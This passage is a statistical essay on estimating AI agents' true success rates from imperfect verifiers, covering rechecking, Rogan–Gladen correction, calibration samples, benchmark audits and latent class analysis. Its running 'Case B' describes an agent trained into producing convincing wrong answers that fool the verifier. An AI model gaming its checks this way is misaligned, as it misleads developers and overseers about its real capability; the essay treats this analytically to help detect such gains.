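By the same arithmetic, rechecking only the accepted attempts gives θ·Se, which is a lower bound on θ. The last two columns of the table below assume a perfect resolver.

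| | True rate | Verifier alone | Rejections rechecked | Acceptances rechecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.40 | 0.480 | 0.520 | 0.360 |
| Case A | 0.55 | 0.585 | 0.640 | 0.495 |
| Case B | 0.40 | 0.540 | 0.580 | 0.360 |

In Case A, where training improves the agent and the verifier's error rates stay fixed, rechecking rejections raises the measured gain from 10.5 points to 12, closer to the true 15. In Case B, where the agent only gets better at producing convincing wrong answers, the false gain of six points remains because the verifier accepted all of those answers and nobody rechecked them. Rechecking acceptances instead would correctly show no gain, for about the same amount of work. Discrepant resolution therefore rechecks the wrong cases when the concern is that training has taught the agent to fool the verifier.

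Rechecking acceptances has the opposite weakness. If training left the true rate at 0.40 but lowered the verifier's sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.80, this method would show a four-point loss that never happened.

Developers can also create an apparent gain by rechecking only one agent. Suppose a team rechecks its new agent's failures, finds that some were correct, and compares the amended score with the old agent's published score. The running example would then show an improvement from 0.48 to 0.52, even with no change in the agent or the verifier. Teams naturally look harder at the failures of the model they are about to release, so this mistake is easy to make in good faith.

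Rechecking rejections works if the verifier almost never accepts wrong answers, just as resolution works best for chlamydia when the new test and culture share few errors. If FA is zero, the rechecked score equals θ. Some answer matchers come close to this, and their main fault is rejecting correct answers, so it was sensible for Xu and colleagues to re-examine rejected mathematics answers. Rechecking rejections would not catch the incomplete repairs that some test suites accept.

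The resolver also has to be very accurate, because most rejected attempts are wrong. In the running example, 480 of the rejected attempts are wrong and 40 are correct. A language model that accepts every correct attempt and one in ten wrong attempts would restore all 40 correct ones but add 48 wrong ones, raising the score to 0.57.

A developer might build such a second look into the verifier itself, so that an attempt passes if either check accepts it. This is an either-test composite, in which false acceptances accumulate, as Schiller and colleagues describe. The combined verifier's sensitivity would rise from 0.90 to 1.00, but its false acceptance rate would also rise from 0.20 to 0.28, so J would increase only from 0.70 to 0.72. An agent trained against this verifier would also need to fool only one of the two checks.

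### Benchmark audits that start from failures

The best-known audit of this kind is OpenAI's February 2026 review of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs, and found that 59.4% of the 138 had material faults in their tests or descriptions. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported.

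The 59.4% therefore comes from tasks that a strong model often failed, and faulty tests are one reason a model fails. It amounts to 82 tasks, so at least 16.4% of the whole benchmark is affected. The true share could be higher, because nobody audited the other 362 tasks.

Choosing tasks by failure also determines which faults an audit can find. OpenAI classified 35.5% of the audited tasks as having tests that demand one particular implementation and 18.8% as having tests that check features the description never mentions. Both faults cause tests to reject correct solutions. Overly lenient tests tend to produce passes, so their tasks are less likely to be sampled. Wang and colleagues examined passing patches instead and found overly lenient tests, so neither set of findings can replace the other.

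Passes can also be misleading when the model has seen material about the task in training. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its reviewers had considered almost impossible. One of these required a parameter that the task description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it knew from the software's release notes when the parameter had been introduced. An audit of failures alone would have missed this evidence of exposure.

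OpenAI then recommended a successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter that read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts flagged 286 tasks. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken. Software engineers reviewed them separately and judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. Reviewers examined only flagged tasks, so this figure too leaves out any faults the filter missed.

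This filter could catch lenient tests because it did not select tasks by failure alone. For 9.4% of all tasks, the fault the engineers named most often was that the tests check too little, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. The scores also suggest that passes need checking. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, so if only 70% are sound, at least a tenth of the benchmark consists of broken tasks that these models passed. Some of those passes may be correct work that happened to satisfy an unreasonable test, but an auditor would have to inspect them to find out.

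### When models dispute the answer key

To check an answer key, auditors often look for questions on which several language models disagree with the official answer. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, did this for cybersecurity benchmarks. They flagged 1,140 questions on which most models disagreed with the key, and an automatic checker with access to web search examined 998 of them. It confirmed an error in the key for 238 questions (23.8%) and found the key correct for 653 (about two-thirds), so siding with the models automatically would be unsafe. Berriche and colleagues state that 23.8% measures how well their flagging works, not the error rate of the benchmarks.

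The balance was different in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024), which used discrepant resolution. The study combined the answers of four language models on 160 examples from each of four datasets for judging whether one text is consistent with another. Two experts, who saw neither answer, relabelled every example on which the models disagreed with the original label. Where the models agreed with the original label, it was kept. The last two columns below are calculated from the study's disagreement and error rates.

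| Dataset | Labels disputed | Labels that experts changed | Models' accuracy, original labels | Models' accuracy, resolved labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 63 | 27 | 60.6% | 77.5% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 55 | 34 | 65.6% | 86.9% |
| VitaminC (fact checking) | 28 | 13 | 82.5% | 90.6% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 36 | 10 | 77.5% | 83.8% |

The experts sided with the models in 84 of 182 disputes, so the original labels contained many real errors. Those 84 corrections are credible because the answers were hidden from the experts. But because the experts rechecked only disagreements, the models' measured accuracy could only rise. In the dialogue dataset, the models and original labels agreed on 105 examples that the experts did not relabel. If a tenth of those labels were wrong, the models' accuracy would be about 80% instead of 86.9%. Nahum and colleagues report that language models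 may perform up to 15% better than the original labels suggest, but how much of that rise comes from this selection is unknown.

Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, audited MedCalc-Bench, which asks models to calculate medical risk scores from patients' notes. An earlier language model, GPT-4, and some scripts had produced its labels. Ye and colleagues ran a newer model five times on each of the 1,047 test questions without showing it the original label, and kept the 887 answers on which the runs largely agreed as new labels. They ranked these questions by how far the new label differed from the old and gave 50 with large differences to physicians. The new labels matched the physician's answer in 37 cases and the old labels in 10.

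The physicians saw mainly the hardest and most disputed questions, so the figures of 20% for the old labels and 74% for the new ones don't measure accuracy across the whole benchmark. Ye and colleagues estimate that at least 27% of the old test labels are wrong or belong to questions whose answer nobody could calculate, which would leave up to 73% sound. No physician checked a sample of the questions on which the old and new labels agreed. Both labels came from language models reading the same notes, so they could well share mistakes.

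The regrading of current models in the same work is stronger evidence, because Ye and colleagues relabelled questions whether or not the old label looked suspicious. On the same 887 questions, four leading models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% with the old labels and 16 to 23 points higher with the new ones. The remaining weakness is that nearly all the new labels came from a single model, so models that misread the notes in the same way as that model would get credit for their errors.

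### Repairing a benchmark and estimating accuracy

Targeted rechecking is a good way to repair a benchmark because it finds wrong labels efficiently, and a wrong label is worth correcting however it is found. The physicians disagreed with 40 of the 50 old labels they checked. If about 27% of all labels are wrong, a random sample of 50 would have contained around 14 wrong ones. The models' confidence also helps locate errors. Nahum and colleagues found that when the models were more than 95% confident in an answer that contradicted the label, the label was wrong over two-thirds of the time.

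Better labels also improve training. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small open model by reinforcement learning, rewarding one for matching the old labels and the other for matching the new ones. Both started at 28% on the 50 questions that physicians had labelled. Late in training, the copy trained on the old labels averaged 38.4%, and the copy trained on the new labels averaged 51.9%.

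The size of that difference, 13.5 points, again depends on how Ye and colleagues chose the questions. On all 887 questions it was 8.7 points, even though the grading labels came from the same source as the second copy's rewards. On three related medical test sets it was about one point. All three results favour the new labels, but the 13.5-point figure would badly mislead a reader about how much relabelling would improve a medical model in general.

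If experts recheck only the labels that models disagree with, they will correct the errors that count against those models and leave the errors that the models share with the answer key. A model from the same family will then tend to score higher on the revised key than an unrelated model of equal ability. Scores from before and after the revision are also not comparable, so a developer has to regrade the old agent's stored answers with the new key before calculating the gain. Regrading removes the difference between versions of the key, but not the errors that the agents share with it.

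An audit of disputed cases could support an estimate if the auditors also checked a random sample of the cases where agent and verifier agree, as Hawkins and colleagues recommend. Without that sample, a developer can count the wrongful rejections the audit found but cannot measure how often the verifier accepts wrong work.

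## Correcting the score with the verifier's measured error rates

A developer who knows both of the verifier's error rates can work out the true success rate without rechecking disputed attempts. The formula p = (1 − Sp) + J·θ predicts the score from the true success rate θ. Subtracting the false acceptance rate, 1 − Sp, from both sides and dividing by J turns it round:

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

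This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). In Case A, the measured score rises from 0.48 before training to 0.585 after, a gain of 10.5 points. The corrected scores are (0.48 − 0.20)/0.70 = 0.40 and (0.585 − 0.20)/0.70 = 0.55, so the corrected gain is 15 points, which equals the true gain.

With these error rates, the expected score lies between 0.20, if every attempt is wrong, and 0.90, if every attempt is right. Correcting a score outside that range gives a success rate below zero or above one. Chance in a small sample can cause this, but Edwards and colleagues note that it can also mean the error rates don't apply to the group under study. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) gives an example from an audit of whether recommended items were in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the judge's specificity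 was estimated from three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

### The price of not knowing the error rates

A developer has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration sample, a set of attempts graded by both the verifier and a more accurate grader. Lee and colleagues describe how to do this when the verifier is a language-model judge and the more accurate graders are people. Suppose people find m₁ of the attempts correct and m₀ incorrect. The estimated sensitivity is the share of the m₁ correct attempts that the judge accepted, and the estimated specificity is the share of the m₀ incorrect attempts that it rejected. The developer puts both estimates into the formula, along with the judge's score on n other attempts.

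The result is uncertain because n is finite and because the calibration sample is finite. Its variance is approximately

Var(θ) = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / J².

The first term inside the brackets is the sampling error of the score, and the other two come from errors in the estimates of specificity and sensitivity. Running the verifier on more attempts shrinks only the first. In Case A, with 1,000 attempts and a calibration sample of 100 correct and 100 incorrect attempts, the corrected success rate after training is 55%, plus or minus 8 points at the 95% confidence level. With unlimited attempts, the margin would still be 7 points.

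A small calibration sample can account for most of the uncertainty in a corrected score. Edwards and colleagues corrected an HIV survey's estimate from 5.3% to 2.4%, but the standard error of the corrected estimate was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself. About four-fifths of the variance came from the 32 uninfected people in the validation study.

Dividing by J² makes the variance of the corrected score much larger when the verifier is weak. The table below uses the same true success rate (0.55) and sample sizes as above, with sensitivity and specificity set equal.

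| J | Sensitivity and specificity | 95% margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 | ±5 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | ±8 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | ±14 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | ±24 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | ±76 |

These margins use the normal approximation, which is inaccurate in small samples. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* states that Rogan and Gladen's original interval is known to perform poorly for this reason. Lee and colleagues use an adjusted interval that adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each of the two calibration counts and makes a similar adjustment to the score. In their simulations with 1,000 attempts and 200 calibration labels, this interval contained the true success rate about 95% of the time. An interval around the raw score almost never did, except near the few success rates where the judge's two kinds of error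 cancel.

They also tried the method on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. The correction removed most of the judge's bias for all six models, but the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide. They give an example in which about 200 labels can bring an interval below ten points, but it uses a score of 0.30, which equals the judge's false acceptance rate. The estimated success rate is therefore zero, and the interval has no lower half. For an agent that is right half the time, the same judge and labels would give an interval about 18 points wide, even with unlimited attempts.

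A developer who can label 200 attempts could instead choose them at random from the new agent's attempts and not use the verifier. In Case A, this would give a margin of 7 points, slightly smaller than the corrected score's. Lee and colleagues work out when correction is the better use of the labels. If sensitivity and specificity are equal and attempts are unlimited, J must be above about 0.71 and the success rate must not be too close to 0 or 1. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though one was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

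### One calibration sample for many agents

The best argument for correction is that the developer may need to pay for labels only once. If the verifier's error rates are the same for every agent, a calibration sample from one agent will work for all later ones. With 200 labels per sample, a team that releases ten versions would then need 200 labels instead of 2,000.

Sensitivity and specificity are better suited to reuse than other measures of a verifier's reliability. Suppose the developer instead recorded the share of accepted attempts that were correct. In the running example, this share is 75% before training but rises to 85% afterwards in Case A, only because the agent solves more tasks. A developer who reused the pre-training shares of correct attempts among accepted and rejected attempts would estimate the new success rate at 47% instead of 55%. Lee and colleagues confirmed the general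 point in a simulation that kept the tested agent's accuracy at 50% and varied the accuracy in the calibration sample from 25% to 75%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased, while the three other corrections they compared did not. But they gave the judge the same error rates in both samples, so the simulation doesn't test whether that assumption holds.

Sharing a calibration sample also makes the estimated gain more precise. Subtracting one corrected score from the other cancels the false acceptance rate, so the corrected gain is the apparent gain divided by J. Any error in J changes the corrected gain proportionally, which matters little when the gain is small. In Case A, one shared sample of 200 labels gives a gain of 15 points with a margin of 6.6. Separate samples of 200 for each agent require twice as many labels and give a margin of 12.

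### When the new agent changes the error rates

In Case B, training changes only the verifier's false acceptance rate, which rises from 0.20 to 0.30. Correcting the new score with the old error rates gives (0.54 − 0.20)/0.70 = 0.486, although the true success rate is still 0.40. The correction therefore increases the false gain from 6 points to 8.6.

Subtracting the old false acceptance rate from the new score leaves J·θ(new) plus the differential term, which comes from the change in error rates. Dividing by the old J recovers the new success rate, θ(new), but also enlarges the differential term. Li, who states this result for successive versions of an agent, also measured large errors of this kind among real coding agents. The confidence interval does not account for this error. With 1,000 attempts per agent and 200 shared labels, the interval for Case B runs from 2.2 to 14.9 points and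 excludes the true gain of zero. Labeling more of the old agent's attempts would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

Correction can also make an accurate raw gain wrong. Suppose that in Case A training also raises the false acceptance rate to 0.30. The new score is 0.63, so the raw gain equals the true gain of 15 points, because shrinkage removes 4.5 points and extra false acceptances add 4.5. Correcting with the old error rates undoes the shrinkage but enlarges the error from the extra false acceptances, giving a gain of 21.4 points. For a true gain of this size, the corrected gain becomes less accurate than the raw one once the false acceptance rate rises from 0.20 to just over 0.24. Reusing the old error rates is safer if the verifier has become harsher on the new agent, because shrinkage and harshness both lower the raw gain and correction at least removes the shrinkage.

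*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested shared calibration on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, whose answer key gives the true accuracy. Two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. Two judge models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, then classified whether each model's reasoning led to the correct answer, with the final answer removed. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration and compared the models on the rest. For shared calibration, Fiedler measured each judge's error rates on Qwen's answers alone and applied them to both models, as a company might when comparing a new model with an established one. The table gives Gemma 3's lead over Qwen in points, with 95% intervals for the corrected figures.

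| Subject and judge | True lead | Raw | Shared calibration | Separate calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −0.8 (−8.6 to +7.2) |

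In all four rows, shared calibration estimated the lead less accurately than the raw scores did, and its interval excluded the true lead. In biology, Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Its J for Qwen was only 0.38, so the mismatch had a large effect. The correction estimated Gemma's accuracy at 24%, but the true figure was 77%.

Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and checking whether the difference could be zero. This check would have given a clear warning in biology. It would have missed the problem in mathematics, where the intervals for the difference included zero under both judges but shared calibration still ranked the worse model higher. Calibrating each model separately avoided that false confidence, but the biology intervals were then about 100 points wide.

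Some of the judges' apparent errors may not be errors, because Fiedler asked them whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient but scored them on whether the final answer matched the key. If a model reached the right letter by bad reasoning, a judge that correctly rejected the reasoning would be marked wrong, lowering its measured sensitivity. The correction fails either way, because the judge's verdicts related differently to the key for the two models. But the two models were unrelated, so the results do not show how much error rates change when a developer trains one agent further.

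Measuring the error rates again on the new agent removes the bias in Case B. The estimate becomes (0.54 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.40, so the corrected gain is zero. With 200 labels for each agent, however, the margin of error on that gain is 14 points. Crayton also got a wide margin when correcting another comparison from the study of invented films, cities and scientists. By the automatic scorer's count, unsupported claims were 11.3 points more common after a prompt that insisted the invented subject existed than after a neutral one. Correcting each prompt's score separately, with 48 calibration replies per prompt, reduced the difference to 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. Regrading all 300 pairs with a language model gave a difference of 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8.

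Other estimators don't use error rates. They need labeled outputs from each agent, but Fiedler reports that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found them more precise than Rogan–Gladen correction.

### A verifier that never objects

Correcting the score only works if the verifier's verdicts vary with the quality of the work. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore and the automatic gate that passes or fails each conversation. In one batch, human reviewers found nine recurring faults, and the gate caught two of them. Across several batches, it caught about 18%. In a batch of 100 conversations, the gate passed all of them, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects.

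No correction can recover the true success rate from that last batch. A gate that passes everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so J is 0 and the formula becomes 0/0. A developer who assumed from the earlier results that the gate caught one failure in five would set specificity at 0.20 and get (1 + 0.20 − 1)/(1 + 0.20 − 1) = 1, which would mean the agent never fails. Any other specificity above zero gives the same answer, because the correction scales up the rejections and there were none.

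The judge behind the gate had detected many of the faults. In a later set of 220 conversations, it noted a suspected bug in 125, mostly in how the agent handled the cart or the customer's confirmation. It could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it recorded nearly all of those faults under brand voice. The gate ignored these scores and failed a conversation only when the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. A developer could therefore have calibrated the judge's notes instead of the gate's verdicts.

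A single analyst confirmed the 23 defects, and Zhang and colleagues drew their conversations from scenarios where the faults the gate is worst at catching are more likely. The gate might therefore miss a smaller share of defects in ordinary use, but a score of 100% from a gate like this would be just as uninformative there.

### Assuming only a range

A developer can assume that the new error rates lie within a range instead of reusing the old rates or measuring new ones. Edwards and colleagues suggest repeating the correction with different plausible values when good validation data are missing. Suppose the old agent's success rate is known to be 0.40, and the developer assumes that the verifier's sensitivity on the new agent is between 0.85 and 0.95 and its false acceptance rate is between 0.20 and 0.30. Ignoring sampling error, the true gain in Case A is then between 3.8 and 19.2 points,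 so the agent has improved. In Case B it is between −3.1 and 12.3 points, so the developer cannot tell whether the agent has improved. The true gain falls within the calculated range in both cases.

The developer can also calculate how much the false acceptance rate would have to rise to explain the whole apparent gain. If sensitivity has not changed, this is the apparent gain divided by the old agent's failure rate. In Case A it is 0.105/0.60, or 17.5 percentage points, which would take the rate from 0.20 to 0.375. In Case B it is 10 points. A reader who thinks a rise that large is likely should not believe the gain.

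*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) also uses ranges for the verifier's error rates, but to stabilize an estimate based on few labels. The method combines a small set of answers graded by both people and a judge with a much larger set graded only by the judge. It finds the success rate, sensitivity and false acceptance rate that make all the observed verdicts most probable, while keeping the last two within set limits. These limits can come from outside knowledge, but the main method calculates them from the human-labelled answers, as the range that contains each rate with 75% probability.

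These limits widen when labels are scarce. If people grade 100 wrong answers and the judge has accepted 20 of them, the limits on the false acceptance rate are about 0.16 and 0.25. If they grade only 20 and the judge has accepted four, the limits are about 0.13 and 0.33. Narrow limits reduce the variance but bias the estimate if they exclude the true rate, and a 75% range will exclude it fairly often. Shen and colleagues accept this risk of bias in exchange for lower variance. Their method lowered mean squared error, which counts both, by up to about 9% compared with methods that treat all answers alike. A version with separate limits for answers on which the judge was more or less confident lowered it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The improvements were largest when labels were fewest.

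However, both sets of answers must come from the same model. The method makes better use of a small calibration sample for one agent, but limits learned from the old agent could exclude the verifier's true error rates on the new agent, which would bias the estimate in much the same way as in Case B. For a comparison of agents before and after training, the range must allow for how much training might have changed the verifier's errors.

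### What a corrected report should disclose

A corrected score looks more authoritative than a raw one, but it depends on more assumptions. Fiedler and Crayton both give checklists for reporting such results. For a claim about an agent's gain, the report should include:

- The raw scores and the corrected ones, with any estimate below zero or above one shown before it is cut off.
- The calibration counts for each agent, showing how many correct and incorrect attempts the verifier accepted and rejected. "Sensitivity 0.90" could rest on ten attempts or a thousand.
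- Whose work the calibration sample contains and how the developer chose it. Crayton's scorer had an F1 of 0.916 on a balanced sample but 0.669 on one weighted towards difficult replies, so error rates from a hard sample would not suit an ordinary one.
- Who graded the sample, and whether they could see the verifier's verdict. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed it, which the study acknowledges pulls graders towards agreement.
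- An interval for the gain that allows for error in both the scores and the calibration sample.
- J for each agent, with an interval for the difference, or a plain statement that nobody has measured it for the new agent.

For Case A, such a report might read: "The test suite accepted 48.0% of attempts before training and 58.5% after. We corrected both scores using the sensitivity (0.90) and specificity (0.80) we measured on 200 of the old agent's attempts. The corrected gain is 15 points (95% confidence interval 8 to 22). We have not measured the error rates on the new agent. If its false acceptance rate were 0.375 instead of 0.20, there would be no gain." For Case B, the report would give a gain of 8.6 points (2 to 15) and state that the gain would disappear if the new agent's false acceptance rate were 0.30, which is its actual rate.

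## Inferring the truth from several imperfect verifiers

Correcting a score requires labels from a better standard, and for some work nobody has one. Experts may disagree about whether a long research report is sound, or charge too much to check it. A developer can still run several imperfect verifiers on every attempt, such as a test suite and two judges from different companies. Latent class analysis uses the pattern of agreement among the verifiers to estimate both the agent's true success rate and each verifier's error rates, without any labelled attempts. Unlike a composite reference standard, it accounts for how often each verifier errs.

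The method assumes that every attempt belongs to one of two latent (unobserved) classes, correct or incorrect. In its basic form it also assumes conditional independence, meaning that within each class, one verifier's mistakes are unrelated to another's. Dawid and Skene published a version for many raters in 1979, and Hui and Walter one for two tests in two populations in 1980.

### Counting the unknowns

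With k verifiers, the unknowns are the true success rate θ and each verifier's sensitivity and specificity, 2k + 1 in total. The verdicts on an attempt can form 2^k patterns, whose frequencies add up to one, so the data supply 2^k − 1 independent numbers.

| Verifiers | Unknowns | Independent frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |

Two verifiers on one population are too few, however many attempts they mark. Three are just enough.

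Hui and Walter estimated the error rates of two tests by applying both tests to two populations. If each test's error rates are the same in both populations, there are six unknowns (two success rates and four error rates) and six independent frequencies from which to estimate them. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis*, a study of an infection in sheep and goats, lists the method's three assumptions: error rates are constant across populations, the tests are conditionally independent, and the populations differ in how common the condition is.

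*When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) describes Gastwirth and Sinclair's analysis of 411 American trials for burglary or car theft. The data included both the jury's verdict and the verdict the judge would have given. Gastwirth and Sinclair treated the two crimes as the two populations and estimated that juries acquitted 19% of guilty defendants, with a standard error of about 4 points. They also estimated that judges would convict 0% of innocent defendants, but the standard error was 40 points, so this estimate was almost worthless.

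A developer might use the old and new agents as the two populations. In Case A, two independent verifiers would be enough to recover the true gain. In Case B, two of the three assumptions fail, because the error rates are not constant and both agents have the same success rate. The model holds error rates constant, so it can explain a rise in acceptance only as a rise in θ. With three verifiers, the developer can avoid this problem by analysing each agent separately.

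### Solving for three verifiers

Let Y be 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for an incorrect one, and let V₁ be the first verifier's verdict, coded the same way. On average V₁ equals its false acceptance rate plus J₁·Y, where J₁ is its Youden index. Measured from their averages, the verdict and the truth are therefore related by

V₁ − p₁ = J₁(Y − θ) + noise,

and the same holds for the other two verifiers. Under conditional independence the noise terms are unrelated, so they vanish when the deviations are multiplied and averaged. For two verifiers this leaves the covariance

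c₁₂ = θ(1 − θ)J₁J₂,

with matching expressions for c₁₃ and c₂₃. For all three verifiers it leaves the third moment

T = θ(1 − θ)(1 − 2θ)J₁J₂J₃.

Every quantity on the left comes from the verdicts alone. The Youden indices cancel in the ratio

R = T²/(c₁₂c₁₃c₂₃) = (1 − 2θ)²/[θ(1 − θ)],

so θ(1 − θ) = 1/(R + 4). Once θ is known, the covariances give each J, and each verifier's acceptance rate then gives its false acceptance rate.

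Suppose all three verifiers have the sensitivity of 0.90 and false acceptance rate of 0.20 from the running example. Before training, each covariance is 0.24 × 0.49 = 0.1176 and T is 0.0165. These give R = 0.167 and θ(1 − θ) = 0.24, so θ is either 0.40 or 0.60. The second solution swaps the labels "correct" and "incorrect" and makes every verifier worse than chance. If the developer rules that out, θ is 0.40. Each J is then √(0.1176/0.24) = 0.70, and each false acceptance rate is 0.48 − 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.20.

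With 1,000 attempts, the 95% margin of error on θ would be about 5 points. Correcting a single verifier's score with 200 labelled attempts would give a margin of nearly 9 points. If the verifiers' mistakes are independent, latent class analysis is cheaper and more precise.

With four or more verifiers there are more frequencies than unknowns, so the developer looks for the values that fit them best. Dawid and Skene's procedure starts with provisional labels, such as the majority vote, and estimates each verifier's error rates against them. It then uses those error rates to recalculate the probability that each attempt is correct, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. In the running example, each acceptance multiplies the odds that an attempt is correct by 0.90/0.20, or 4.5. Three acceptances raise the odds from 0.40:0.60 to about 61:1, a probability of 98%.

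### When verifiers share mistakes

If the three verifiers were copies of one program, the second and third acceptances would add no information, and the probability would be 75% instead of 98%. The next table shows what the three-verifier solution gives in this situation and four others, all with a true success rate of 0.40.

| Situation | Estimated θ | True J of each verifier | Estimated J |
|---|---|---|---|
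| Before training, independent mistakes | 0.40 | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 |
| Case B, only the first verifier's false acceptances rise | 0.40 | 0.60, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.60, 0.70, 0.70 |
| Case B, all three accept the same convincing wrong answers | 0.47 | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.72, 0.72, 0.72 |
| Before training, three copies | 0.48 | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Before training, two copies and one independent verifier | 0.48 | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.47 |

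The second row is the best argument for the method. Training has taught the agent to get wrong answers past the first verifier, and we can detect this without any labels by comparing that verifier with the other two. The method correctly estimates that the gain is zero and that the first verifier's J has dropped to 0.60.

In the third row, an eighth of the new agent's wrong answers are convincing enough that all three verifiers accept them. This raises each false acceptance rate to 0.30, as in Case B. But the analysis puts most of these answers in the "correct" class, because the verifiers agree on them. As a result, the analysis gives a false gain of 7 points, slightly larger than the 6 points from the raw scores, and makes the verifiers appear to have improved.

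Three copies always agree, so the estimates make them look perfect and put θ at their raw score, 0.48. When only two are copies, those two still look perfect, and the independent verifier looks much worse than it is because it disagrees with them. A developer who trusted these figures might discard the one verifier that adds information.

Researchers have seen the same pattern where they could check the answers. Spencer cites data from Pepe and Janes on three hearing tests given to 666 people whose true status was known from a gold standard. The tests were poor, with true J values between 0.21 and 0.27, but latent class analysis estimated them at between 0.59 and 0.71. It also estimated that 54% of the people had impaired hearing, while the gold standard found 42%.

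In another of Spencer's examples, a survey asked 954 graduates in three different ways whether they had ever received a failing or near-failing grade. University records showed that about a quarter of those who had received one did not admit it when asked directly. Latent class analysis estimated that figure at 1 or 2%. Graduates who concealed or forgot a bad grade presumably did so more than once, and that consistency made their false answers look true.

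Spencer builds on a result by Uebersax to explain the direction of these errors. If the classifiers do better than chance, and an item's true class adds no information about the verdicts once its latent class is known, then the estimated error rates cannot exceed the true ones. The result does not establish whether the estimate of θ is too high or too low.

### Models that fit equally well

The third row of the table is more troubling because two explanations predict exactly the same frequency for all eight patterns of verdicts. Either 40% of attempts are correct and the verifiers share some mistakes, or 47% are correct and their mistakes are independent. Collecting more attempts would never show which is right. With a fourth verifier of the same kind, the second explanation would no longer fit exactly, but its prediction for the share of attempts with any given number of acceptances would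 still be within a quarter of a percentage point of the actual share.

Vacek examined dependence between tests in 1985, and later statisticians proposed many models for it. According to a summary by the NIH, the US medical research agency, Albert and Dodd's *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (2004) showed that the models' estimates depend on the assumed dependence structure, and that it is nearly impossible to tell the competing models apart. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues' review similarly cites two studies in which models fitted well but gave different sensitivities and specificities.

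Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, derived formulas for the estimates in terms of the raw data, which showed how much the estimates depend on independence. They concluded that the estimators "have no basis when it fails" and cautioned against using the method in practice. In the milder journal version, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), they ask researchers to justify their assumptions about dependence, partly from biological knowledge of how each test produces its result.

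One reply from defenders of the method is to add dependence terms to the model. For incorrect work, *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* defines the term for a pair of tests as the share that both reject minus the product of their specificities. In the third row of the table this is 0.56 − 0.49 = 0.07, and under independence it would be zero. But each term adds an unknown to estimate. With three verifiers, the model without these terms already needs all the available frequencies. With four, six frequencies are left over, but the six pairs of verifiers need twelve terms, one per pair for correct work and one for incorrect work.

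Researchers therefore have to decide in advance which pairs of tests are independent. The sheep and goat study allowed for dependence between its two similar antibody tests and between its PCR test and its culture, but assumed that the antibody tests were independent of the other two. *Diagnostic accuracy of three tests for Salmonella Typhi infection in adult patients* assumed full independence because its three tests detect different things. A developer could similarly argue that a test suite and a judge err for different reasons, because the suite runs the program and the judge reads it.

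Using verifiers that work differently doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco, 2016) points out that tests can err together because they detect severe cases more easily than mild ones. Similarly, a test suite and a judge could both miss a subtle bug, even though the test suite runs the code and the judge reads it.

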